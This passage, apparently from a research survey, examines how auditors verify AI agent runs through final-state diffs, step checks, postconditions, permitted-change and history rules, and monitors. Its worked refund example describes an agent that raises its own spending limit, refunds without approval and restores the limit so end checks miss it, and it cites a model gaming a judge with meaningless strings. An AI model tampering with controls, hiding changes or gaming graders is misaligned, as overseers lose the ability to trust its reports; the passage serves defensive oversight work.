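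The headline rates of 27 to 78% and 83% are mainly a reason to read the record of what agents say and do, and SABench's 12.8% is a reason to check more of the final state. Only 38 of 674 completed runs on ProductWebBench (5.6%) and 6 of 255 attempts at the bank (2.4%) are evidence specifically for step checks. Even in those cases, the website agents were often just repairing their own mistakes, and the bank's timestamps would have been enough without step checks.

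The claim that auditors need step checks to catch bad runs has little published support so far, but it could still be right for the cases that matter most. The agents in these studies were mostly making mistakes or taking shortcuts on ordinary tasks. An agent trying to hide a change would have good reason to undo it afterward, so a check at the end of the run may miss deliberate violations more often than accidental ones, though none of these studies tests this.

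Step checks also find overlooked changes sooner, which the count doesn't reflect. About half of the SABench runs with unauthorized writes (169 of 337, including runs that missed the goal) had one that people outside the organization could see, such as a reply to the wrong client. A step check runs after the action, so it couldn't prevent that reply, but it could stop the agent from sending a second one.

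The obvious experiment would be to apply step checks and a complete final diff to the same runs and count how often they disagree. No published study appears to have done this. The closest ones each lack a piece:

- Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, recorded 14 models' tool calls, the logs of the services they used and a snapshot after each run. A language model acting alone as judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full evidence revealed. The comparison was with a judge, not with a state diff.
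- Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, did use a complete final diff, and found that a benchmark's own end check had passed 18 of 20 damaging runs on one task, but ran no step checks.
- ProductWebBench compared its replays with a limited set of end checks, not with a complete diff.

The experiment wouldn't need much new tooling. The framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) already logs every state transition, tool call and message, and takes a snapshot of the environment before and after each run. Someone with those logs could compute both verdicts from one set of runs.

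### What final-state checks do well

A final-state check is easy to write and run. The person writing it has to work out one correct result, or a few conditions that any correct result must meet, and ordinary code does the rest quickly, giving the same answer every time. AgentPex, by contrast, works from 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its actions for the airline alone. Judging one run takes about nine calls to a language model and a little over two minutes. It costs only about two cents, so the greater burden is likely to be the time people spend deciding which of the reported violations matter.

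Sharma and colleagues discuss this problem. If an agent adds two prices correctly without the calculator, it may have ignored an unnecessary rule. Instructions for agents tend to mix requirements with advice, and a tool that extracts rules from them can't always separate the two. A final-state check avoids this difficulty because it doesn't evaluate the agent's method.

It also catches failures that a review of the agent's conduct can miss. For example, an agent can be polite, follow every formatting instruction and still book the wrong flight. Sharma and colleagues tested whether AgentPex's score for following output rules could predict which runs had failed the benchmark's check of the outcome. At the threshold they report, the score flagged 48% of the failed runs. Its overall performance was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

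A check of the final state lets an agent take any series of actions, but it can fail a good run if it accepts only one outcome. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on τ²-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Cao and colleagues found a similar flaw in a task where the agent should refuse to cancel or change a ticket and the target is an unchanged database. GPT-5 refused correctly, then offered a new booking for 186 dollars, which the airline's policy allows. The customer accepted, and the run passed only because the conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking, which would have changed the database.

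Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks the agent's conduct as well as the result. The refund must have gone through, the ticket must be closed, and the agent must have called the tool for verifying the customer's identity.

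## Writing the expected state when the agent chooses its own actions

Külper and colleagues could list the expected run count for each start of regedit in advance because their script fixed the actions. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so an auditor can't prepare such a list. But the auditor can write down in advance what each possible action should and shouldn't do to the system, then apply the matching statement after the agent acts. This makes the expected state depend on the action and the state before it, rather than on a position in a script.

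### Four kinds of expectation

The strictest kind of expectation predicts the exact next state:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

The function $T$ is a model of the tools. For the refund tool, it adds one refund with the given order, amount and name if the amount is within the limit or the name field isn't empty. Otherwise it changes nothing. Any difference from the state $T$ predicts fails the check, including damage nobody foresaw. But someone has to write and maintain a second version of the system's logic. *FlyCatcher* (2026) automates part of this work for ordinary software by using a language model to produce checkers. These keep a "shadow state", their own record of what the system should contain, and update it at each call that can change the system.

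A postcondition is a statement that must be true after an action if the action did what it should. It can refer to the earlier state as well:

$$Q_a(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

For a refund, $Q_a$ could be that the order has one more refund than before, for the requested amount. This condition leaves the rest of the database unchecked. Programmers often pair a postcondition with a precondition. *StateMirror* (2026) defines them so that any input that satisfies the precondition should lead to an output that satisfies the postcondition. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) relates similar descriptions of agents' tools to STRIPS and PDDL, two languages for automated planning that represent each action by its preconditions and effects.

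A permitted-change rule limits what else may happen:

$$\text{Diff}(s_t, s_{t+1}) \subseteq \text{Allowed}(a_t).$$

The permitted-change rule requires every entry in the state diff to be on a list of changes that the action may make. A refund call that does nothing passes this rule, since an empty diff fits any list, so the postcondition has to check that the required changes happened. Using both comes close to predicting the exact next state, but nobody has to predict details such as a new record's ID.

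A history rule takes in the whole run so far. The store's rule on approvals is

$$a_t = \text{refund}(o, x) \text{ and } x > 100 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approved}(o, x) \in s_k \text{ for some } k \le t.$$

In words, if the agent refunds an amount $x$ above 100 on order $o$, a supervisor must already have approved that amount for that order. *Cordon* (2026) describes side effects that nobody can judge from the action or any single earlier event, because the evidence is spread across several. The refund case is simpler because the approvals system keeps its entries, so the auditor only has to look at $s_t$. If approvals disappeared after use, the auditor would need the earlier states too.

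### Applying them to the refund runs

For the table below, $T$ describes the store's tools as they actually work, and the list of permitted changes doesn't include any settings.

| Expectation | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact next state of the store | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Postcondition of each action | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted change | Pass | Fail when the agent raises the limit and when it restores it | Pass |
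| Approval before any refund over 100 | Pass | Fail at the refund | Fail at the refund |

All three runs match the exact next state because the tools worked as built each time. Such a $T$ tests the tools, but the refund agent's faults lie in how it used them. The store could instead write $T$ for the tool it should have had, which looks up the name in the approvals system. This $T$ would predict no refund in run C, because Lee never approved one, so run C would fail. Run B would still pass, because the agent raised the limit to 200, so a refund of 140 no longer needs an approver.

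Predicting the exact state could make the check fail run A, the only honest run of the three, if the check also covers the approvals system. After the agent writes to Lee, an approval appears there, and no model of the tools can predict whether Lee will approve. A permitted-change rule avoids this problem because its list can include an approval by Lee without requiring one.

The postconditions also hold everywhere. For example, when the agent in run B sets the limit to 200, the limit is 200 afterward. A true postcondition shows that the action worked, but not that the agent should have taken it.

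The permitted-change rule catches the tampering if the list of permitted changes is drawn from the task. That list would leave out the limit, because issuing a refund never requires changing it. A list drawn from the settings tool's documentation would include the limit, because the documentation says the tool may change it, so run B would pass.

The history rule catches the missing approval in both B and C, as long as the auditor can read the approvals system. Its threshold must be the fixed number 100 rather than the current limit in the store, because the raised limit would let run B pass this check too.

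To catch both faults in run B, the auditor needs the permitted-change rule as well as the history rule.

### Failing every unlisted change

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a strict permitted-change rule to whole runs. It tests nine models on 224 tasks in replicas of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). The software snapshots every table before and after the run and computes the state diff. Each task has a list of assertions. An assertion gives a type of change (added, deleted or updated), a table, conditions on the record's fields, and the number of records that should match.

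Every change in the diff must match an assertion or involve only fields that the task marks as irrelevant, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the task, and the run scores zero however much of the job the agent finished. Pysklo and colleagues call this rule a closed-world invariant.

An auditor could apply the same rule to the diff of each step, but would have to rewrite many of the assertions. In one sample task, the agent has to create a calendar event for a watch party at Hillcrest Observatory Field. It may enter the location when it creates the event or add it later. Either way, the diff for the whole run shows one new event with the right location. But if the agent adds the location later, the diff of the step that creates the event shows no location, and an assertion written for the finished event would fail.

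After each action, an auditor can check only the assertions' ban on unlisted changes. The assertions also require certain changes, but the auditor can't test for those until the end, because most of the job is still undone after the first action.

Applying the ban at every step would catch run B, whose overall diff contains no change to the limit. It would also flag an agent that put an event on the wrong day and then moved it. Such corrections could be fairly common. Pysklo and colleagues had a language model look for recovery behavior in a sample of their runs, and of the 3,625 runs that showed some, it recorded backtracking in 20%. That figure doesn't separate agents that undid a write from those that abandoned a line of search.

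*EvoUndo* (2026) checks changes one at a time, in a system where agents modify their own harnesses. Each modification comes with a declared list of effects, and the software rejects the modification if the snapshots or the execution trace contain an effect not on the list. In a test, the researchers removed at least one real effect from each of 300 declarations, and the software caught all 300. It raised no false alarms on 300 complete declarations, or on another 300 cases in which only details such as timestamps and thread IDs varied.

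So comparing a diff with a list is reliable, at least within the part of the system that the software models. The test didn't cover the harder job of deciding what belongs on the list. For example, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* points out that one write in a business system can set off others through automatic rules. The list has to include these writes, or the check will count them as the agent's errors.

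### Matching writes and ignoring reads

Another approach is to compare the agent's actions with a reference solution, but only the actions that change something. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, built a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios, set on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, chat, shopping and so on. For each scenario, human annotators wrote down the smallest set of writes that does the job and marked which writes depend on which. The agent may read as much as it likes. The verifier then works as follows:

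1. It counts the agent's writes by tool. The counts must equal those in the reference solution.
2. It goes through the reference writes and looks for a matching write by the agent. Values such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering must be identical, while a language model compares free text such as the body of a message.
3. For each match, it confirms that the writes it depends on have already taken place. Independent writes can come in any order.
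4. If the scenario sets a time, the agent's write may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labeled runs. It agreed with the labels on 98% of them, and 99% of its passes were correct. When they gave the same language model all of the agent's actions and the same criteria, but not the matching procedure, it agreed with the labels on 72% of runs, and only 53% of its passes were correct. Breaking the expectation into small, mostly exact comparisons made the verdicts much more accurate.

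The labels behind these figures record the verdict that the verifier should have given under the benchmark's own rules. Those rules assume that no two writes are equivalent, so an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference solution uses Chats. An agent that adds an event in the wrong place, deletes it and adds it correctly also fails, because it has made too many writes. The 99% therefore shows that the software applies the rules accurately, but the rules may still fail acceptable runs.

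According to Froger and colleagues, checking a sequence of writes is equivalent to comparing the actual state with the correct one after every write. Apart from the order of independent writes, this is true if each write has exactly the effect its call requests. The designers of a simulated phone can ensure this, but in other systems a call may fail halfway.

For the refund task, a reference solution would contain a message to Lee and a refund that depends on it. Run A passes, but Runs B and C fail because neither agent wrote to Lee. The verifier can check this without access to the approvals system. But an agent that asked Lee and then issued the refund without waiting for an answer would also pass, unless the reference made the refund depend on Lee's reply as well. Similarly, the agent in Rupawalla's bank made a transfer while its request was still pending.

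### Postconditions for each stage

A developer can also fix the stages of a job in advance and let the agent choose its actions within each one. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each stage, such as implementing or verifying a fix for a software bug, has preconditions and postconditions.

Before any run, the software checks that the preconditions of every stage follow from what earlier stages should have established. This depends on an assumption that the model can carry out a stage properly if its preconditions hold. After a run, the software tests the assumption by checking whether the postconditions came true. It uses three methods, depending on the postcondition:

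- Lean evaluates statements with an exact definition, such as whether an output has the required format.
- Python programs handle tests that are outside Lean's reach, such as whether a web link works.
- A language model judges statements that exist only in ordinary language.

In one case, GPT-5.2 tried to fix a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, but addressed only the symptom. The check traced the failure to the verification stage, which had accepted the fix although some tests were still failing. The software then rewrote that stage's instructions to require the agent to trace the whole chain of errors and run the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

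The wider evidence for these checks is indirect. On questions about AI research papers that the agents had first answered incorrectly, revisions guided by the checks solved about 7 percentage points more than revisions by a language model alone. The set contained only 20 problems. This result suggests that the checks often point to a stage worth changing, but it does not show that they find the stage that caused the failure.

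### Checking before the action

The systems above examine what an agent has done. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a monitor that also decides whether the next action may go ahead. The monitor summarizes the run so far by recording the facts the agent has established, the source of each fact, the limits in force, and the obligations still open.

Their example is a refund of 127 on order 4821. The agent looks up the order, and the monitor notes that the customer hasn't shipped the item back yet. The agent checks the return policy and then calls the refund tool. The call has the right form, but the monitor blocks it because the store must receive the item first. The agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. (*StateMirror* has a similar check for coding agents, which compares what a proposed command takes for granted, such as the existence of a file,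 with the actual workspace.)

This is a history rule that the monitor enforces in advance. The same summary supports rules about totals, such as a budget that several purchases could exceed together even if each is acceptable alone, and rules about stale information. If an agent checked someone's calendar at the start of a long conversation, the monitor could require the agent to check it again before booking a meeting.

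Barke and Murali's essay sets out a research program and doesn't test a working monitor. One of the two problems it identifies with history rules is that they cover only the events someone chose to record. If a rule requires an agent to read an email before answering it, an agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then answers still passes. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding everything that isn't explicitly allowed, which is the idea behind the permitted-change rule.

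The other problem is that the same run can produce different logs. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without a release in between. One agent acquires the file and hands the work to a second agent, which acquires it too. The run passes if the log records the first agent's release at the handover, but fails if the log records it after the second agent has finished. Whoever writes the rule therefore also has to define when each event counts as having happened.

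### When no program can decide

Some expectations can't be tested exactly. A program can confirm that the agent sent Lee a message, but not that the message explained the refund fairly. Designers usually have a language model judge such expectations, and they leave as little to it as they can. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, the judging model must quote the passage that supports each of its decisions, and it can't override a program's finding about actions, their order or the final state.

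A judge can be a weak point even when its role is small. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their verifier to train a model, the model learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. The messages contained no meaningful information, but the judge accepted them. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on writing style.

How well can models judge individual steps? Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models on research questions, tool-use exercises and customer-service tasks. Human experts gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

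| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | Calling the right tool and reading its output correctly |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little or no effect | Trying a valid web address that turns out to be down |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action unchanged |

The 0 label exists so that exploring doesn't count as an error, because an agent in an unfamiliar system often has to try things to find out how they work.

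A further rule gives −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong one, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent picks the wrong order and then refunds it, both steps get −1. A postcondition would pass the refund, because the tool did refund the order that the agent named. The labels show how far the error spread, and an auditor who wants the cause needs to find the first −1.

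Two experts labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Both could see suggested labels from three language models, which may have made them agree more often. To check this, Fan and colleagues had other people label 100 of the runs without suggestions, and those labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. People therefore disagree on roughly one step in six to nine, and no judge can be expected to match such labels much more often than people do.

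Fan and colleagues then had 20 models do the same job. The best, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or that there was none. Every model scored lower on both measures in the longest quarter of the runs. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

Fan and colleagues examined the best proprietary judge and the best open-source one more closely and found that both gave +1 too readily and had the most difficulty with steps labeled 0. Whether a search was useful often becomes clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use the results. The judges in this experiment saw the complete run, so a judge that has to decide before the agent's next action would probably do worse on these steps.

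### Too strict and too loose

An expectation that is too strict fails good runs. Besides self-correction and equivalent writes, slow systems are a common cause of these false failures, because a correct change may not be visible yet when the check runs. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore gives each postcondition a third possible verdict, "unknown". Fan and colleagues found that model judges can also be too strict, sometimes marking correct steps as wrong because of requirements the judges had made up.

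If the expected state is specified too loosely, a test can pass a run that made unwanted changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looked for runs that two benchmarks should have failed but passed. Planting omissions and wrong values produced no confirmed case, but both benchmarks passed runs that did the task and also changed something else. In two of AppWorld's task templates, the tests didn't count added records, and one more assertion per template would fix that. WorkArena already has a check for unwanted changes, but it relies on evidence in the web page that has usually disappeared by the time the check runs. The expectation itself is sound, so running the check right after the action might be enough.

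The same gap explains the damaging runs that passed in Khurdi's experiment. The benchmark's check covered the status of a change request, but the agents had altered its description, closing notes or implementation plan, or a work note on an incident. People write checks starting from the goal, so they tend to list what should change and forget what shouldn't. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 529 tasks specify actions the agent must take, and 107 specify actions it must not take.

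Showing someone the diff does not fully replace a list of permitted changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports tests in which a coding agent received a summary of all file changes after each command, including commands with hidden destructive effects. In one task, the agent noticed that a formatting script had deleted documentation, and it went back to an earlier snapshot. In another, a command damaged configuration files. The agent saw that the files had changed, read them, and decided that the changes "appear to be expected validation fixes".

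Making every rule stricter would fail some harmless runs. A rule that fails run B for raising the spending limit and restoring it would also fail an agent that puts a calendar event on the wrong day and then moves it back. The diffs look alike because each contains an unlisted change that the agent later reverses. But even a brief change to the spending limit matters because the limit is a control on the agent, while a calendar event that spends a minute on the wrong day usually harms nobody.

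An auditor can build this into the expectation by listing the things that must never change during the task, such as limits, permissions and logs, and checking them after every action:

$$\text{Diff}(s_t, s_{t+1}) \cap \text{OffLimits} = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Everything else can wait for a complete diff at the end, except actions that nobody can undo. Barke and Murali similarly separate violations that an agent can recover from, which call for a new plan, from those it can't, such as an email already sent, which call for stopping or bringing in a person. An agent that repairs its own mistakes would then pass, and run B would still fail. However, the off-limits list has to be complete, and no published study has measured how many false alarms such a split would avoid.

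### Expectations drafted by a language model

Writing postconditions and lists for every tool is a lot of work, and researchers increasingly have a language model write the first draft. *Contract2Tool* (2026) has a model describe what each tool needs and what it produces. A second program then maps the model's wording to a fixed vocabulary, for example by replacing "event identifier" with the standard name for that variable. It also handles duplicates and malformed entries. This catches errors of form, but a description that uses the right vocabulary and omits one of the tool's effects would still pass.

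In *Agent-Diff*, two language models wrote the tasks and drafted their assertions, and people reviewed the results. As Pysklo and colleagues describe it, the review mainly established that an agent could carry out the task with the information and permissions it had, which doesn't show whether the assertions are too strict or too loose.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how good such drafts are. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conditions for their workflows, and the researchers reviewed all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows from their main experiments, finding 36 errors (2.5%). Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed the check before the run. This result doesn't show whether the errors would have affected the checks after a run.

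All 36 errors made a condition too weak. For an auditor, this is worse than making it too strict, because people notice an overly strict condition when it fails a good run, but nothing draws attention to a weak one. A reviewer who tests a draft only on successful runs will miss the weak conditions.

The remedy is to test the draft on bad runs as well. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier by altering correct solutions, knowing which changes would keep them valid and which would make them wrong, and checking that the verifier judged each one correctly. For the refund task, runs A, B and C would be a reasonable start, since a draft that accepts all three runs has missed both the tampering and the false approval. Froger and colleagues note that such tests cover only behavior that someone anticipated, so they also had people label real runs.

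## Reading the state between actions

Once an auditor has written down what should be true after an action, something has to read the actual state. ADARE's host waits for each command to finish before it tests, but it can be hard to tell when an AI agent's action has finished. Reading the state can also change it, and some actions cause harm before any test can run.

### Where a step ends

The obvious time to check is after each tool call. This works for the refund tool, which makes one change per call, but many agents can also write and run scripts. Suppose the agent in run B had put its three changes into one script, so that a single call raised the limit to 200, refunded 140 and set the limit back to 100. A call that makes $k$ writes takes the system through the states

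$$s_t = s_{t,0},\; s_{t,1},\; \dots,\; s_{t,k} = s_{t+1},$$

and a step check reads only the last of them. The limit is 100 before and after the call, so the check passes. A step check on a script with fifty writes can miss as much as a final-state check on a run with fifty actions.

To catch the tampering, the auditor has to record each write instead of comparing two states. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with database triggers, small programs that the database runs whenever a table changes. Each write leaves an entry, even if a later write reverses the change. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, has a simpler version. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* reports that the benchmark keeps a counter for each table that goes up with every row added, changed or removed. In a store with such counters, the script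 would raise the count for the settings table by two, even though the limit ended where it started. The counter wouldn't show what the values had been.

Browser tasks have a similar problem. BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena's tasks, checks once per step, but a step may contain several actions. An agent can fill in a field nobody asked for and submit the form in the same step, so WorkArena's check for unwanted changes comes too late. The same audit tried checking after every field, using 12 extra fields. The check caught all 12 when the extra field came first, but when it came last, the check caught only the four drop-down menus and missed the eight text and reference fields.

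The probable cause is timing. The page registers a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but registers a change to a text box only when the user moves to another element. If the user goes straight to the submit button, a new page loads and erases the warning before the check can read it. A repaired version that stored the warning outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. The evidence had to last until the check ran, so checking more often was not enough alone.

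Some tools return before their work is finished, for instance after placing an email in a queue. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) discusses this problem for whole runs. A write that is still pending when the evaluator scores a run can change the outcome afterward, so the score is final only once there is evidence that the write succeeded or failed. An auditor who checks state after every action has the same problem at each step. Sometimes the auditor can force the work to finish. For example, databases can postpone certain rules until just before they save a group of changes. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch software makes the database run these rules immediately, then collects the writes they cause.

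If several tools run in parallel, a diff of the whole batch shows their combined effect but not which call caused each change. The auditor can run the calls one at a time, label each write with the call that made it, or treat the batch as a single step. EffectMatch labels its records and also locks the relevant tables, so no other program can change them between the first reading and the save.

### Five sources of evidence

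| Source | What it shows | What it costs | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | Everything stored in the sandbox at one moment | Time and storage, which grow with the system | The system may have to pause |
| Database diff | Every row added, removed or changed overall | Access to all the tables before and after | Locks can make other users wait |
| Targeted query | Whether particular records have the expected values | One quick request per fact | Usually nothing, but reading can change some tools |
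| Screenshot | What a user would see | Little, plus software to interpret the image | Usually nothing, unless the auditor has to open another page |
| Trace of tool calls | What the agent requested, in what order, and the responses | Little, since the harness already handles this data | Nothing in the environment |

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. An agent has permission to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The change sets off a database trigger that also adds a notification nobody approved. The trace shows a permitted call and a successful response, and a query about the invoice correctly shows that it is paid. Only a diff that covers the notifications table shows the extra notification.

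To test this, Zhang and colleagues used triggers to introduce extra writes, missing rows and altered values in three database tasks, so the agent's commands stayed the same as in a correct run. A checker that examined only the commands approved all 27 faulty runs. EffectMatch, which compared the resulting changes with the approved ones, rejected all 27. When the command itself contained an unapproved write, the command checker caught it every time.

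A trace shows the order of the calls, which a diff leaves out. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a patient asks an agent to reschedule an appointment but keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call returns a success code, so software that looks only for errors finds nothing wrong. The trace contains evidence of the mistake, but someone has to write a rule about the order before software can detect it.

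Diffs can be fast on a local system. EffectMatch took about 3 ms to compare 500 changes. Across 18 business tasks, holding the agent's changes in a private copy and checking them before saving added a median of about 1 ms. On a PostgreSQL database, checking that no change could go unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 ms. Remote services would take longer, and the auditor may not have the access needed for a full diff.

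Reading a system's state can change it. ADARE's test program leaves traces on the machine it examines, and some tools change whenever anyone calls them. *ProbeID* (2026), a method for confirming a tool's identity by sending it test calls, demonstrates this with a tool that adds to a running total on every call and returns the result. When the tests shared one session, the genuine tool no longer matched its own earlier answers. Starting a fresh copy of the tool for each set of tests fixed this. A fresh copy wouldn't help an auditor, though, because it wouldn't contain the agent's changes. The auditor needs read-only access to the original, or a copy of its current state.

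A reading can also go out of date. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents in applications whose records change during the task. In one workflow, the limit on an insurance policy changes after the agent has read it and before the agent calculates how much of a claim to approve. An auditor who knows only the new limit can't tell whether the agent misread the policy or relied on an old value. The auditor also needs to know what the limit was when the agent read it.

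### Late and partial effects

A tool's response may not match what happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes four ways this can cause trouble:

- The request times out after reaching the server, so the agent gets an error although the action may have worked.
- The action worked, but a reading taken straight afterward still shows the old value.
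- Only part of the action worked, and the tool may still report success.
- Another program changed the record after the agent last read it, so the action fails.

An agent that retries after every error may send the same payment twice. The paper's solution is to put a wrapper around each tool, which runs a read-only test of the postcondition before any retry. The wrapper reports success if the test returns "true", repeats the request if it returns "false", and waits and tests again if it returns "unknown". If the service supports it, each request also carries a key that lets the server recognize a repeat.

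The third value is necessary because many services keep several copies of their data and don't update them all at once, so a reading can be unclear. A test with only two answers would have to call that reading "false", which leads to a duplicate, or "true", which can hide a failure. An auditor who had to choose between pass and fail would make the same errors in a report.

EffectMatch also has a third verdict, "indeterminate", for when it can't establish that it observed every change within its scope. Waiting may resolve the problem if the reading came too early, but not if the reading covers too little of the state.

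The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. In the first, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends one welcome message. In the second, it records an invoice. They ran each method 25 times at each of three fault levels.

| Task | Faults | Success, retry only | Success, with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, with wrapper |
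|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The gain in success is statistically clear only for the customer task at the high fault level, where 35% of requests timed out. The drop in duplicates is more consistent. In a separate comparison at the medium fault level, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, against 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for retrying without a check. The check therefore seems to matter more than the retry. No version removed only the "unknown" verdict, so its effect wasn't measured.

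The customer results also show that a narrow postcondition can mislead. With the wrapper, every run at the high fault level counted as a success, but 20% of them repeated an action that should happen only once. The postcondition given for this task covers only the customer's status and activation time, so a run that sent two welcome messages would pass.

### Checking before the action

Some errors can be detected before the agent acts. *StateMirror* detects them in coding agents by comparing the agents' commands with the workspace. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) checks whether a shell command has valid syntax, whether the program exists, and whether it accepts the given options.

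| | StateMirror | Althoubi's command checker |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 2,508 actions by four coding agents | 9,930 commands for 482 tools |
| Source of the invalid actions | The agents' own errors | Deliberate changes to valid commands |
| Invalid actions caught | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| Valid actions flagged | 5.8% (64 of 1,107) | 10.0%, or 7.0% if the checker abstains on ambiguous options |
| Median time per action | 1.5 ms | 2.55 ms |

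StateMirror's 72.2% is probably the better guide to practice, because its errors came from real runs. In live use, StateMirror raised 50 warnings over 3,829 actions, and 46 of the flagged actions then failed. In another test on 79 tasks, blocking flagged actions cut the agent's working time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks either way. In Althoubi's test, the checks on syntax and on whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relies on incomplete help texts.

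Althoubi also studied edits that go wrong without an error message. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and the file has shifted by one line, the edit overwrites the wrong text. In tests, a one-line shift caused edits by line number to corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced, and required an exact match, failed with an error instead.

Althoubi argues that restoring an earlier state can't catch silent errors, because software usually restores state only after an error message. That's a good argument against waiting for error messages, but not against checking the state after every action. If an agent edits the wrong lines without triggering an error, a diff taken after the edit would show the mistake.

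Both tools check whether an action is possible, not whether it is right. A refund of 140 with "Lee" in the approval field would pass both checks, since the refund tool exists and accepts the values. To catch an error there, the auditor would need a rule about approvals, like the one in Barke and Murali's proposed monitor.

Even a good rule can't detect a harmful effect that isn't visible before the action. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases in which the information available before the action was identical, but one action in each pair had a hidden extra effect. Using only this information, GPT-5.6 Sol allowed the actions in 8 pairs and withheld them in 30, so it correctly allowed 8 good actions and blocked 30 bad ones. Any check made before the action has to treat both cases in a pair alike, so whenever it allows the good action, it also allows the bad one. A check on the actual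 effects got all 76 cases right.

EffectMatch avoids this problem by checking after the action has run but before its changes become permanent. In the invoice example, it makes the changes inside a database transaction, finds the extra notification and cancels all the changes. This works in databases and some other systems that can hold changes for inspection. On GitHub, EffectMatch could only read the result afterward and stop later work. Its results come mainly from planted faults. In a test with live agents, all 108 runs produced the right changes, so the test showed that the check allows correct work but could not show whether it catches agents' own mistakes.

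If the system can't hold a change and nobody can undo it, only a check before the action can prevent the harm. A step check, which runs after an action, can only stop the next one. Wang, Pei and colleagues measured how much this matters by running 32 small tasks, such as processing orders, three times each and planting a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. In the order tasks, every update left a permanent record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it but couldn't erase the record of the change.

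| Intervention | Correct final result | No unsafe action on the way | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Interruption during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Interruption, with the cause identified | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Repairs made at the end of a run fixed nearly every final result but did not make any run safer. Interrupting the agent during the run prevented most of the unsafe actions, because the fault often came before the harm. For example, an agent that has selected the wrong order can be stopped before it changes that order. In the remaining failures, the harmful action was irreversible and happened before the next checkpoint.

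The system found all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the other 24. This is good evidence for monitoring agents during a run, although it doesn't directly test checking each step against a written expected state. The workflows were also small and the faults were planted, and agents' own errors would probably be harder to detect.

### What a snapshot can restore

ADARE restores a clean snapshot before every run. An auditor can do the same with an agent's sandbox, including its files, databases and running programs. But restoring the sandbox doesn't recall an email or reverse a change in an outside service. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute describes a cyber test it ran with open internet access, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Resetting the test machines could not undo those actions.

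Restoring a snapshot during a run can cause new errors. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase, chooses a supplier and authorizes payment. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

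Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of past authorizations where a restore doesn't affect it and the agent can't change it. If the restored agent asks for the same approval again, the software reuses the earlier one. The record must also link each request to its purchase. Without those links, the software can't determine whether a repeated request is for the same laptop or a new one. They prove that two records with the same requests and authorizations can require opposite decisions if the links differ.

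Shared services can also carry changes from one run to the next. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* notes that waiting for a pending write settles the outcome of the current run but may leave the result visible to the next one. The auditor therefore has to reset or isolate the service as well as the sandbox.

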